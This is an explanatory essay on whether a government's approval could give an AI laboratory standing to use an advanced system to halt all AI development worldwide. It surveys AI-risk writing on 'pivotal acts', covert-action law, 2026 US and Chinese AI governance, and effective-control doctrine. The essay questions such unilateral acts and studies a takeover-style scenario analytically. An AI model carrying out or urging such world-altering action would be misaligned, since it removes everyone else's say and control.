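# Can an authoritarian state's approval entitle anyone to take world-altering AI action?

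## What does it mean to have standing to act for humanity?

In political philosophy, legitimacy is the moral right to rule. Most writing on the subject concerns a state and the people who live in it. Advanced AI raises a wider problem, because a government might approve a use of AI that changes life for everyone on Earth, most of whom live under other governments and had no part in the decision. Does that approval give anyone the right to go ahead, and does it matter whether the government is authoritarian or elected?

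Suppose a country's leading AI laboratory has an advanced system that can halt all other AI development worldwide. The laboratory asks its government for permission to use the system, and the government approves. This halt is an example of a world-altering AI action, which is a use of advanced AI by one actor that changes the situation of all humanity and is hard to reverse. The case has three versions, with the same laboratory, system, chance of success and effect abroad. Only the government differs.

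In the elected version, voters can remove the government in free and competitive elections. In the consultative version, nobody can vote the rulers out, but before deciding, the rulers hear from regions, religious bodies, trades and other groups, and officials have to answer objections. In the one-party version, the ruling party's leaders approve the halt without asking anyone outside the party. Here, an authoritarian state is one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and competitive elections. Both the consultative and the one-party governments are therefore authoritarian, although life under the two might be very different.

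### The pivotal act

The idea of such an action comes from writers on AI risk, who call it a "pivotal act". A reference page on LessWrong, an online forum, defines pivotal acts as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The page compares AI research to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, systems far more capable than any human. Ordinary cards change nothing, since the dealing goes on until an ace turns up. A card that permanently kept the aces from appearing would change the game, though not necessarily for the better. The halt is a card of that sort. But a pivotal act is good by definition, so anyone who calls the halt "pivotal" has already judged its effects, without addressing who may decide on it.

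Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, rejects the usual argument that the first group to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely should use it to shut down other AGI projects. AGI means AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. The argument's premises are that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values, and that if the first group lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. Critch accepts these premises, except that Critch would say "the world", and not the group, lets the other projects continue. Critch argues that the conclusion does not follow, because a developer could show influential outsiders what its systems can do and win their help with regulation.

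Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Critch quotes at length in a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is much less hopeful. He argues that stopping one company leaves another free to build the dangerous system a year later, and that stopping them all would require a great deal of power. The two agree about the danger but disagree about whether enough outsiders would listen in time. A commenter on Critch's first essay thought this was the biggest crux, and added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan.

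Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, reports often hearing the objection that a small part of humanity should not have so much control over the future. Soares agrees that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but argues that because none exists, the task of ending the period of danger falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it. In Soares's view, that group must avoid fixing the future according to its own values and should pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. One reader objected that agreement among major powers need not take decades, since Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968 and states signed it in 1972.

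Soares's answer addresses the worry about what the actor does afterwards fairly well, but it addresses the halt itself less well. A group that hands back every later decision has still decided for everyone that the danger was great enough to stop AI development, and it also decides when the danger is over.

### Power, permissibility, standing and acceptance

People arguing about the halt often confuse four questions: whether someone has the power to carry it out, whether carrying it out would be wrong, whether that person has the right to decide on it, and whether other people accept that they have that right.

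Whether anyone would have the power to take world-altering AI action is a factual question, and a disputed one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some writers expect the first state to reach superintelligence to be able to take over the world, but it also cites doubters. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The hypothetical case assumes that the laboratory has the power, but this does not settle whether the laboratory may use it.

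An act is permissible if it would not be wrong, all things considered. A passer-by who breaks a window to put out a fire in an empty house does nothing wrong, but has no right to decide what happens to the house. Whether the halt is permissible depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it, how much harm it does, and how far an actor should trust its own judgement. The last factor matters because of the unilateralist's curse. When several actors could each take a step alone, the one that most overrates the step is the most likely to take it.

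Standing is a right to make a decision on behalf of the people it affects. Someone can have standing and still decide badly. A parent who picks a poor school for a child has made an unwise choice, but it was the parent's choice to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) similarly describes political authority as a right to rule, which includes a right to issue commands and possibly a right to enforce them. Good results do not confer that right. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper on whether a superintelligent system could govern people, argues that an agent may demonstrably produce better policies and still leave open whether it has the right to govern. This reasoning does not depend on the ruler being an AI, so it applies equally to a government that expects the halt to save lives.

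Critch comes close to the same distinction in a passage headed "It Matters Who Does Things". Critch argues that humanity should have some means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to build it. The reasons are mostly about consequences. A developer with such plans frightens its rivals, who then race harder and take more risks. If the rivals never found out, much of this objection would no longer apply, but an objection based on standing still would.

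Popular acceptance, finally, is a fact about what people believe. Social scientists often call this legitimacy too, following Max Weber, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* entry separates this descriptive concept from the normative one. A government may be widely accepted because it controls the news, or unpopular despite an excellent claim to rule. If most of the world cheered once the halt was over, that would be good evidence that people were glad of it, but it would not show that anyone had the right to decide on it beforehand.

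### From a people to its government, and from that government to everyone else

Authorization is approval by a body that claims the right to give it. The laboratory needs the government's authorization because a private company has no obvious claim to decide for humanity on its own. But a government can pass on only the rights it has, just as a shop manager can authorize an assistant to open the till in the manager's own shop but not the one next door.

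A claim to standing therefore depends on two entitlements. The government needs a domestic mandate, which entitles it to decide for its own people, and external standing, which entitles it to decide for people outside the country. The halt requires both because it stops AI developers at home and abroad. Philosophers have studied domestic mandates for much longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they historically tied legitimacy to the state and to decisions within it. Many now find that too narrow, and how the concept applies internationally is still an open question.

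Regime type directly affects the domestic mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* summarizes two tests of legitimacy. For the American philosopher John Rawls, political power is legitimate only when its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. For the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, legitimate law must trace back to communication among free and equal citizens. Applying either test requires knowing how the country makes its decisions. The elected government can meet both most easily, although winning an election does not guarantee that it will. The consultative government can at least cite objections that it heard and answered. The one-party government cannot, and its defenders usually appeal instead to considerations such as its leaders' ability or the results they achieve. Those appeals also concern the government's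 relation to its own people.

A software engineer in Nairobi whose work the halt ends would have no say in any of the three versions. She can't vote in the elected country, none of the groups that the consultative government heard speaks for her, and the ruling party does not answer to her. The tests from Rawls and Habermas do not help the approving government, because both refer to citizens and she is not a citizen of any of these countries.

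Regime type might still matter indirectly to the engineer in Nairobi. Perhaps a government must represent its own people before it can speak for them abroad. Rawls held a similar view, sorting regimes partly by whether other peoples owe them equal respect. If that is right, the one-party government may lack the right to speak even for its own people, let alone to decide for her. It does not follow that the elected government can decide for her, since a right to speak for one's own people abroad is much narrower than a right to decide for other nations.

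Regime type might also be evidence of how a government would treat outsiders. Tomás B. (2025) asked LessWrong readers, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, referring to the Chinese Communist Party and the United States government. Erich Grunewald replied that the United States has more checks and balances, including voters, courts and a free press, and that Chinese censorship would make the world less likely to hear of reckless behaviour or warning signs. The commenter Afterimage slightly preferred the United States but still had trouble seeing a good outcome for people who are neither American nor Chinese. Another commenter, sanyer, expected control of a superintelligence to undermine the checks and balances that make a country democratic.

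These are forum opinions, none based on measurements. Still, Grunewald's point is plausible, and it gives outsiders a reason to expect the elected government to take more care, or at least to expect to learn of its mistakes sooner. That is relevant to whether the halt would be permissible. But it gives the engineer in Nairobi no say, so its relevance to external standing is arguable at best.

### How many people a national vote would leave out

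*World Population Prospects 2024*, still the UN Population Division's flagship edition, puts the world's estimated population in mid-2025 at 8.232 billion. Suppose, generously, that the approving government first holds a referendum and every resident, infants included, votes for the halt.

| Unanimous vote in | People (millions) | Share of humanity | Share left unconsulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,416.1 | 17.2% | 82.8% |
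| United States | 347.3 | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| Both countries | 1,763.4 | 21.4% | 78.6% |

A unanimous Chinese vote would leave about 6.8 billion people unconsulted, and a unanimous American vote about 7.9 billion. The choice of source or of whom to count makes little difference. Worldometer's *most populous countries* puts China at 17.02% of the world's population in 2026 and the United States at 4.20%. The UN figure for China excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and adding Hong Kong and Macao changes China's share by a tenth of a percentage point. Among people aged 15 and over, roughly 81% live outside China and 95% outside the United States.

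These numbers are a problem for the view that an election at home gives a government standing to act for people abroad. The American vote would leave out a billion more people than the Chinese one. If support at home conferred external standing in proportion to its size, China would have a better claim than the United States, and India, with 1,463.9 million people, would have a slightly better claim than China. Covering half of humanity would take unanimous votes in the seven most populous countries: India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

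Involving more governments raises the share of people with some say. Critch recommends something like this, a "pivotal process" in which several states and companies each carry out part of a change that no single actor imposes. Critch's main reason is safety, but such a process would also provide better standing than one government's approval. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking what would happen to countries that refused to take part. A coalition of seven governments covering half the world would face the same question from the other half.

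The arithmetic does not prove that the people left out were wronged. Governments affect foreigners all the time without asking them. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates, people in Lagos may lose their jobs, and few would say that Nigerians should have had a vote. But the Fed is setting policy for its own economy and can reverse the decision at a later meeting. The halt is meant to stop what people abroad are doing, and they could not easily undo it.

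## Who would actually give the approval in China and in the United States?

A government's approval can be a law that a parliament debated for months or a single page that a president signed in secret. Either might satisfy a laboratory that wants permission to halt all other AI development, but they differ in how much the public took part. China and the United States are the closest real counterparts to the one-party and elected governments in the case. In both countries, several offices might give the approval, but far fewer could withhold it.

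As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from American companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. No lab in either country has shown a system that could halt AI development worldwide. Both cases are therefore hypothetical, and the Chinese case is somewhat more so.

### China's chain of approval

On paper, the highest authority in China is the National People's Congress (NPC), a legislature of nearly 3,000 deputies that meets in full once a year. Its Standing Committee, with about 170 members, does most of the legislating between sessions. The State Council, the cabinet under the premier, answers to both, and the ministries and regulators answer to the State Council. The Standing Committee can annul State Council regulations that conflict with the law, and the NPC can dismiss the premier and the president. Under these formal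 rules, the legislature could block the halt.

In practice, the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the cabinet. Its top leaders sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, a body of about seven people led by Xi Jinping, who is also state president and head of the armed forces. Since 2018 the first article of the constitution has described Party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, and a 2024 revision of the law governing the State Council requires the cabinet to carry out the Party leadership's decisions. The Party also chooses the candidates for senior state posts, including those in the legislature that supervises the cabinet.

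The Cyberspace Administration of China registers AI models. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register if its service could sway public opinion. The rules exempt organizations that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that used its own system to halt its rivals would not be offering it to the public, so it might never need to register. The regulator is also not independent of the leadership. It shares its staff and offices with the secretariat of a Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi chairs. Its officials could raise doubts about the halt, but they could not overrule the leadership.

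A request to carry out the halt would probably pass from a ministry or the regulator to a Party commission, and then to the Politburo Standing Committee or to Xi alone. If the plan needed military hackers, it would also go to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also heads. Outsiders know little about how these bodies reach decisions, so the exact route is a guess.

Hardly anyone outside the leadership could refuse. Chinese courts do not hear administrative lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. The legislature has occasionally rejected bills. In April 1999, a highway bill that would have introduced a fuel tax fell one vote short in the Standing Committee, which passed it that October. But delaying a tax for six months is much easier than blocking a security operation that Xi has already approved. Informal resistance seems more likely, although none of the people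 who might resist has a right to be consulted. The laboratory's founders might never ask for approval, its engineers might stall, or a general might warn that the plan would start a war.

### What a vote in the legislature adds

China's leaders can still seek formal approval when they want it. On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee voted to ratify an agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China initiated and will host. The *Beijing Daily* (2026) printed the decision in full. Its single sentence approves the agreement that the government's representative signed in Shanghai on 16 July.

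By then the leadership had publicly committed itself. Xi had announced the organization in July, and 38 countries had become founding members, according to Cao and Sun's (2026) report on a Foreign Ministry briefing about the vote. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China showed its sincerity and commitment by being the first to ratify. A commentary in the *Economic Daily* (2026) praised the speed of the process, which took less than four months from announcement to ratification. Neither article describes the vote as a point at which the plan might have failed.

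*China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), a report by the official news agency Xinhua, gives no vote count but shows how much the committee formally controls. At the same meeting, members adopted several laws and removed the minister of industry and information technology, whose ministry oversees much of the AI industry. The committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, then called for more effective Party building within the people's congress system, which shows that the legislature is not a separate body checking the Party.

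The order of events proves little by itself, because American presidents also announce and sign treaties before the Senate votes on them. But senators sometimes reject a treaty, as they did in 1999 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton had signed three years earlier. Chinese deputies can dissent, and in 1992 about a third of those present declined to vote for the Three Gorges Dam, but the government built it anyway.

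Ratification still commits China in law, assures other governments that the promise is official, and leaves a public text that critics can quote later. A vote on the halt could do the same, but it would not add the consent of people who were free to refuse. The leadership could easily arrange the vote after the halt was over.

### What an American president could approve alone

No federal law requires an American laboratory to ask permission before using its own model. But halting rivals would mean breaking into or disabling their computers, which is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act exempts lawfully authorized work by intelligence and law enforcement agencies, so the laboratory would need the government to make the halt a government operation.

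A US president could approve action against foreign laboratories almost alone. The law on covert action requires the president to sign a written finding that the operation supports foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must also inform the intelligence committees of Congress or, in extraordinary circumstances, only eight senior members. The members informed can object but cannot veto the operation, though Congress can later cut off its funding. For a military cyber operation, the defence secretary may have up to 48 hours afterwards to notify Congress. Neither route requires the consent of the country where the targeted computers are.

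Closing laboratories inside the United States would be harder. A covert action finding cannot authorize anyone to break a federal statute or violate the Constitution. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that year that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. A president who wanted to shut down every rival American laboratory would probably need a new law. So American law protects domestic AI companies, which can sue and lobby, much more than it protects the engineer in Nairobi, who cannot vote in the country that would end her work.

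Events in 2026 suggest that a president can go further in practice than these rules imply. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up government testing of advanced models before release. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a clause under which the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a process whose details are classified, according to Just Security. The government then gets 30 days' access; an earlier draft proposed 90, according to Lawfare. Within days of the signing, OpenAI promised to comply.

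The government soon went beyond the voluntary arrangement. In June the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, says the government forced Fable and a related model, Mythos, off public access by applying export controls to them. It calls the result an emerging system of de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 was apparently available to only a few American companies, at the government's request. The June ban is a small real example of the problem in the halt case, because officials of an elected government decided what people abroad, who had no vote, could do with an AI system.

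American voters knew little more about the rules. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House completed its testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

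Trump has since relied on agreements with the companies. In October he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force builds on a September accord between Trump and AI executives that Trump calls "morally binding". In December six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

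On paper, the Chinese process was in some respects more formal. China published its registration rules and put its AI agreement to a legislative vote, while the White House kept its framework secret and made its accord without Congress. The American process had the advantage that people outside the White House could challenge it. Journalists and lawyers attacked the framework in print, and members of Congress wrote bills to replace it.

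### What the bills of 2026 would change

Three proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, were before Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

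| Proposal | Who would test models | Main federal powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

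Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does. That would still be a real change, because even if a company got the same answer from the same officials, it would get it under a public law that Congress had debated. But the Act's licence concerns the release of a model, so a laboratory that used its system against rivals without releasing it might not need one.

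The SAFE AI Act would come closer to addressing the halt, because government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, but this would not help the laboratory's rivals, because the laboratory intends to stop them.

The draft's emergency power matters more. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost at once, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. Truman lost in 1952 because Congress had not authorized him to take over the mills, but an official who ordered a company to stop a dangerous model under this law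 would already have Congress's authority. The power would cover only dangerous models, so it could not be used to stop every rival, and nothing in these descriptions of the bills would authorize a laboratory to disable computers abroad.

### A democratic state's act and a democratically authorized act

An act by a democratic state is one that its officials take while holding office under a system of free and competitive elections. The act is democratically authorized only if the people, or representatives they can remove, also approved it or acts of its kind, knowing roughly what they were approving and able to refuse. If a president signs a secret finding to halt AI development worldwide, a democratic state has acted, but the halt is not democratically authorized, and most voters would learn of it afterwards, if at all.

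Authorization comes in degrees. The June ban had some democratic backing, because Congress gave the executive broad power over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual legal basis for such controls. But few of the members who voted for that law were probably thinking of foreigners using a chatbot, and a law about frontier models would have given the ban a firmer basis. The covert action law gives the halt even weaker support, because it sets out how a president may approve secret operations, not whether this one would be acceptable.

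Voters arguably authorize secret decisions when they elect a president, since everyone knows that presidents make them and no country could run an intelligence service if each operation needed a public vote. But that authorization depends partly on voters being able to punish the president once the secret comes out, and on a successor being able to change course. After the halt, voters could still remove the president, but they could not easily restore what the halt had ended. An act that is harder to reverse therefore needs more of its authorization beforehand.

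But a long, open debate in Congress about whether to disable other countries' AI laboratories would warn those laboratories, and they might hurry or hide their work. Congress could reduce this problem by authorizing a kind of act without naming the day or the target. It authorized force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001 three days after they happened, and left the details to the president. Presidents then relied on that authorization for two decades, including against groups that had no part in the attacks. They could stretch a general permission to halt dangerous AI in the same way.

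An authoritarian state can also act with democratic authorization if its rulers put a question to a free vote and obey the result. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile held such a vote in 1988 on whether he should rule for eight more years. He lost, and left the presidency in 1990. If China's leaders put the halt to a referendum, let people campaign against it and counted the votes honestly, the halt would have better democratic authorization at home than a halt an American president ordered in secret. But China has never held a national referendum, and a vote like the one in November could not substitute for one, because the Party controls who sits on the Standing Committee.

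## Does effective control of a country give its government a right to decide?

If China's leaders approved the halt, other governments would treat the decision as China's, even though Chinese voters cannot remove those leaders. Under the effective-control doctrine, whoever governs a country's territory has traditionally counted as its government in international law, regardless of how they came to power. A defender of the one-party government could therefore argue that control alone gives it the standing to approve the halt.

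### How international law identifies a government

In international law a state is a lasting legal person with its own territory, treaties and debts, but it can act only through people. Roth (2015), in *Whither Democratic Legitimism?*, describes the state as a principal and the government as its agent. The rights belong to the state, and the government exercises them on its behalf. The state keeps its rights and debts when a revolution replaces its government.

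Recognition is one government's acceptance of another as the government of its state. Talmon (1999), in *Who is a legitimate government in exile?*, explains that recognition can express either a willingness to have relations with the other government or an opinion on its legal status. A government is free to refuse relations, but it is supposed to apply legal criteria when it gives an opinion on status. For example, a president can refuse to send an ambassador to a dictator and still accept that the dictator's signature binds the country.

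Under the traditional test, rulers have effective control if they run the administration across most of the country, the population generally obeys them, no rival governs in their place, and their rule looks likely to last. They must also act for themselves, a requirement that Pavlopoulos (2024) calls autonomy in *The International Legal Criteria for Governmental Status*. This requirement explains why Canada stopped recognizing the Vichy government of France during the Second World War, and why most states rejected the government that came to power in Cambodia under Vietnamese occupation in 1979.

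Traditionally, how rulers took power does not affect whether their government is lawful, because otherwise no revolution could produce a lawful government. France, the United States and China all trace their present constitutions to revolutions. As Pavlopoulos argues, international law presumes that each state is free to change its constitution, and a successful revolution is one way of doing so. A rule against unconstitutional governments would limit that freedom.

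Lawyers also use the phrase "effective control" for an unrelated test, which determines when a state is responsible for an armed group's acts and has no bearing on who governs the state. The United States had armed and paid the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel group. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' crimes only if it had effective control of the operations in which they committed them.

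### The Tinoco arbitration

The classic case on effective control began in January 1917, when Costa Rica's secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, used the army to overthrow President Alfredo González. Tinoco called an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, and introduced a new constitution. He governed until August 1919, when he resigned and left for Europe. The next government restored the old constitution and annulled his contracts with private parties.

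This harmed two British-owned companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in banknotes from the Tinoco period, and an oil company held a concession to explore about half the country. Britain took up their claims and agreed with Costa Rica to let William Howard Taft, then Chief Justice of the United States, decide the dispute.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's government had never been a real one because it had broken the 1871 constitution and several leading powers, including Britain, had refused to recognize it. Taft rejected this in his award, *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923). He wrote that it was "a contradiction in terms" to expect a revolutionary government to obey the constitution it had overthrown. Under Tinoco, the courts sat, the congress passed laws, and for two years nobody else claimed to govern. Even the committee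 that later called for Tinoco's indictment admitted that "the country applauded" his election.

Taft treated recognition as evidence of control. Twenty governments, including the Vatican, had recognized Tinoco. The United States had refused because he took power illegally, and Britain, France and Italy probably followed its lead. A refusal usually suggests that a government lacks control, but Taft gave less weight to refusals based on how the government began, because they are weak evidence of whether it governs. Britain's earlier refusal also did not prevent it from bringing the claims, because Costa Rica had not changed its position in reliance on that refusal.

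Britain won this argument but lost most of the case. The bank's claim rested on $200,000 that it had paid to Tinoco and his brother as the regime collapsed. Half was for Tinoco's expenses abroad, and half was an advance of four years' salary and expenses for his brother as minister to Italy. Taft found that the bank must have known the money was for their personal use, and awarded the bank only a mortgage that Costa Rica had obtained from the brother's widow. The oil concession failed because only one chamber of congress had approved it, and it included tax exemptions that required the approval of the full congress under Tinoco's own constitution.

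A government can be real while some of its acts are invalid. In the halt case, the laboratory would need approval from a body with the power to give it under the country's own law. If the body lacked that power, the government's control of the country would not make the approval valid. Annulling the approval later would also achieve less than annulment did in Costa Rica, because the halt is hard to reverse.

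### Three policies on coups

In 1907, ten years before Tinoco's coup, the Ecuadorean diplomat Carlos Tobar proposed that the American republics refuse to recognize governments that came to power by revolution against the constitution. Under the Tobar doctrine, recognition would wait until the people had approved the new government in free elections. The five Central American republics put a similar rule into a treaty that year, and Costa Rica relied on it against Britain. Taft answered that the treaty could not change the law for countries outside it. He added that all the signatories except Nicaragua had recognized Tinoco after his election anyway, apparently accepting a result with only 259 opposing votes.

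Rómulo Betancourt, Venezuela's president from 1959 to 1964, went further and broke off relations with undemocratic governments of both left and right, including those of Cuba and the Dominican Republic. He had first taken power through a coup in 1945. Venezuela gave up this policy, known as the Betancourt doctrine, after Rafael Caldera became president in 1969. By then, the military governed much of South America.

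Mexico took the opposite course. In 1930 its foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, announced that Mexico would stop issuing declarations of recognition, because they implied a judgement on other countries' internal affairs. Instead, it would keep its diplomats in place or withdraw them. Mexico had reason to dislike such judgements, since the United States had withheld recognition from President Álvaro Obregón until 1923 while pressing him over oil and land.

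The Estrada doctrine has lasted best. Britain stopped formally recognizing governments in 1980, and in 2016 the International Law Association found Estrada's reasoning in the practice of most of the states it studied. But a government that doesn't announce recognition still has to decide whose ambassador to receive, and a bank has to know who may withdraw a state's deposits. Both usually deal with whoever is in control, so the policy favours people who seize power in a coup, even though it doesn't endorse them.

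### Has democracy replaced control?

In September 1991 Haiti's army overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide, who had won about two-thirds of the vote in an internationally monitored election. The UN General Assembly demanded his return. In 1994 the Security Council authorized a multinational force to remove the military leaders, and Aristide went back to office that October. Other states had continued to treat him as Haiti's president during the three years he did not control the country.

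In *The Emerging Right to Democratic Governance* (1992), the American lawyer Thomas Franck concluded from such events that democracy was becoming an entitlement that international law would promote and protect. He traced this entitlement through the rules on self-determination, free expression and free elections, which had all grown more demanding since 1945. If he was right, governments would increasingly need their people's consent for other states to accept them.

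Over twenty years later, Erika de Wet, a professor of international law, argued that no such rule had formed. A customary rule forms only when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. Gathii (2015), in *Introduction to the AJIL Unbound Symposium on Recognition of Governments*, explains that de Wet relied mainly on African practice. There was plenty of evidence against such a rule. For example, after Egypt's army removed the elected president Mohamed Morsi in 2013, other states dealt with the government that replaced him.

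Six scholars replied to de Wet. Jure Vidmar agreed that a government's claim to represent its state still rests mainly on control, but thought that states may consider human rights when neither side in a conflict controls the whole country. Jean d'Aspremont also agreed, and doubted that treating changes of government as breaches of international law was much use. Roth thought that de Wet had expected too much of the Haitian case. In his view, states made an exception there because almost everyone could see that Haitians had rejected the army's rule, and such an exception is a much smaller change than a rule in favour of democracy.

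Christina Cerna disagreed most directly. Instead of custom, she relied on treaties, including the Inter-American Democratic Charter and similar European and African texts, and concluded that democracy and human rights had replaced effective control. Vasiliki Saranti made the narrower claim that a regional custom was forming in the Americas. Obiora Okafor asked whether the right of self-determination in the two main UN human rights covenants might discourage states from recognizing undemocratic governments.

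The regional treaties are good evidence for the countries that joined them, but they do not bind China. Of the two covenants, China has ratified only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Both include a right to self-determination, but states have never agreed that it requires competitive elections.

Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Identifying Governments in International Law*, argues that since the early 1990s control has not been enough when a rival has a valid claim under the country's existing constitution. On this view, the rival is the government even if it has never governed, as with Adama Barrow, who won Gambia's 2016 election while Yahya Jammeh refused to leave office. Pavlopoulos adds that the constitution need not be democratic. Hasar (2025), in *Recognition of Governments and the Prohibition of Intervention*, keeps the older view that control is generally required, but accepts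 that recognition by the whole international community may make up for a lack of control.

This disagreement makes no difference for China, whose government passes both tests because it controls the mainland and the constitution provides for the Party's leadership. Only a requirement of democracy would exclude it, and no such requirement has become general law. Roth's criticism that constitutional tests can amount to "a formula for locking in established elites" applies here too.

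### Who sits for China, Myanmar and Afghanistan

The UN must decide who represents each member state. A nine-member Credentials Committee examines delegates' papers and reports to the General Assembly. UN lawyers have described this as a procedural matter that does not settle who governs a country. But when two governments claim the same seat, the Assembly must choose one or postpone the decision. This is the only regular process in which all states take a collective position on such disputes.

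The longest such dispute was over China. The Communist Party had won the mainland by the end of 1949, but Chiang Kai-shek's defeated government, by then on Taiwan, kept China's seat and its Security Council veto for another 22 years. In 1950 the Assembly could agree only that such cases should depend on the purposes of the UN Charter and "the circumstances of each case". From 1961 the United States and its allies got the Assembly to require a two-thirds majority for any change. In 1970 Beijing won a simple majority, by 51 votes to 49, but not the two-thirds it needed to take the seat.

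On 25 October 1971 the UN General Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to seat Beijing's representatives and expel Chiang's. Beijing had controlled the mainland since 1949, but the balance of votes in the Assembly had since shifted, partly because many newly independent states had joined. Neither government had much claim to be democratic, since Chiang ruled Taiwan under martial law. The resolution was worded as restoring the People's Republic's rights, and it recognized the republic's representatives as China's only lawful ones. It gave Beijing China's vote and veto, but no right to speak for any other member.

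By contrast, Myanmar's UN seat has stayed with Kyaw Moe Tun, the ambassador who sided with the elected government after the army overthrew it in February 2021. In September 2026 the military-backed government called him illegitimate, according to *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). *U Kyaw Moe Tun must remain Myanmar's Permanent Representative* (Khin Ohmar, 2026) lists China, Russia and the United States among the members of that year's credentials committee. He kept the seat again in December, according to *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar's seat at the United Nations* (DVB, 2026).

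Yet the junta appeared for Myanmar at the ICJ from 2022, in a case about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. On 19 November 2026 the court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against them in 2016 and 2017. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), a statement by 191 organizations, argues that the army therefore has no legitimacy to represent the country. That is a strong moral argument, but Pavlopoulos warns that if the law required rulers to respect human rights to count as a government, their state might escape responsibility for what they did.

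The Taliban have controlled almost all of Afghanistan since August 2021, but diplomats of the fallen republic have kept the country's UN mission. In July 2025 Russia became the first state to formally recognize the Taliban government. Many other states deal with it without recognizing it, and Hasar notes that some have signed agreements with it while explicitly refusing recognition. Syria's new rulers had an easier time at the UN. Ahmed al-Sharaa's forces took Damascus in December 2024, and in September 2025 he addressed the General Assembly as president. He had not been elected, but Bashar al-Assad had fled and no rival government was claiming Syria's seat.

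In recent practice, control still matters most when nobody else has a serious claim to govern, but an overthrown government can sometimes keep its seat for years. Neither pattern suggests that states have agreed to require elections.

### What recognition allows, and where it stops

A government gains considerable powers when others accept it as its state's agent. According to Talmon, a recognized government in exile can, among other things, bind its state, dispose of the state's assets abroad, protect its nationals, represent it in court and consent to armed intervention on its territory. Hasar adds control of embassies and immunity from foreign courts. Each of these powers has a limit that matters for the halt.

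| Power | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Making treaties | A restored government generally inherits the treaties of the rulers it replaced | A treaty does not bind a state that has not agreed to it |
| Holding the state's assets abroad | Libya's rebels gained access to state funds after major powers recognized them in 2011 | The power covers only that state's property |
| Consenting to foreign troops | Sierra Leone's ousted president asked Nigeria for help after the coup of 1997 | Consent covers only that state's territory |
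| Representing the state in court | Myanmar's junta defended it at the ICJ | The government answers for one state only |

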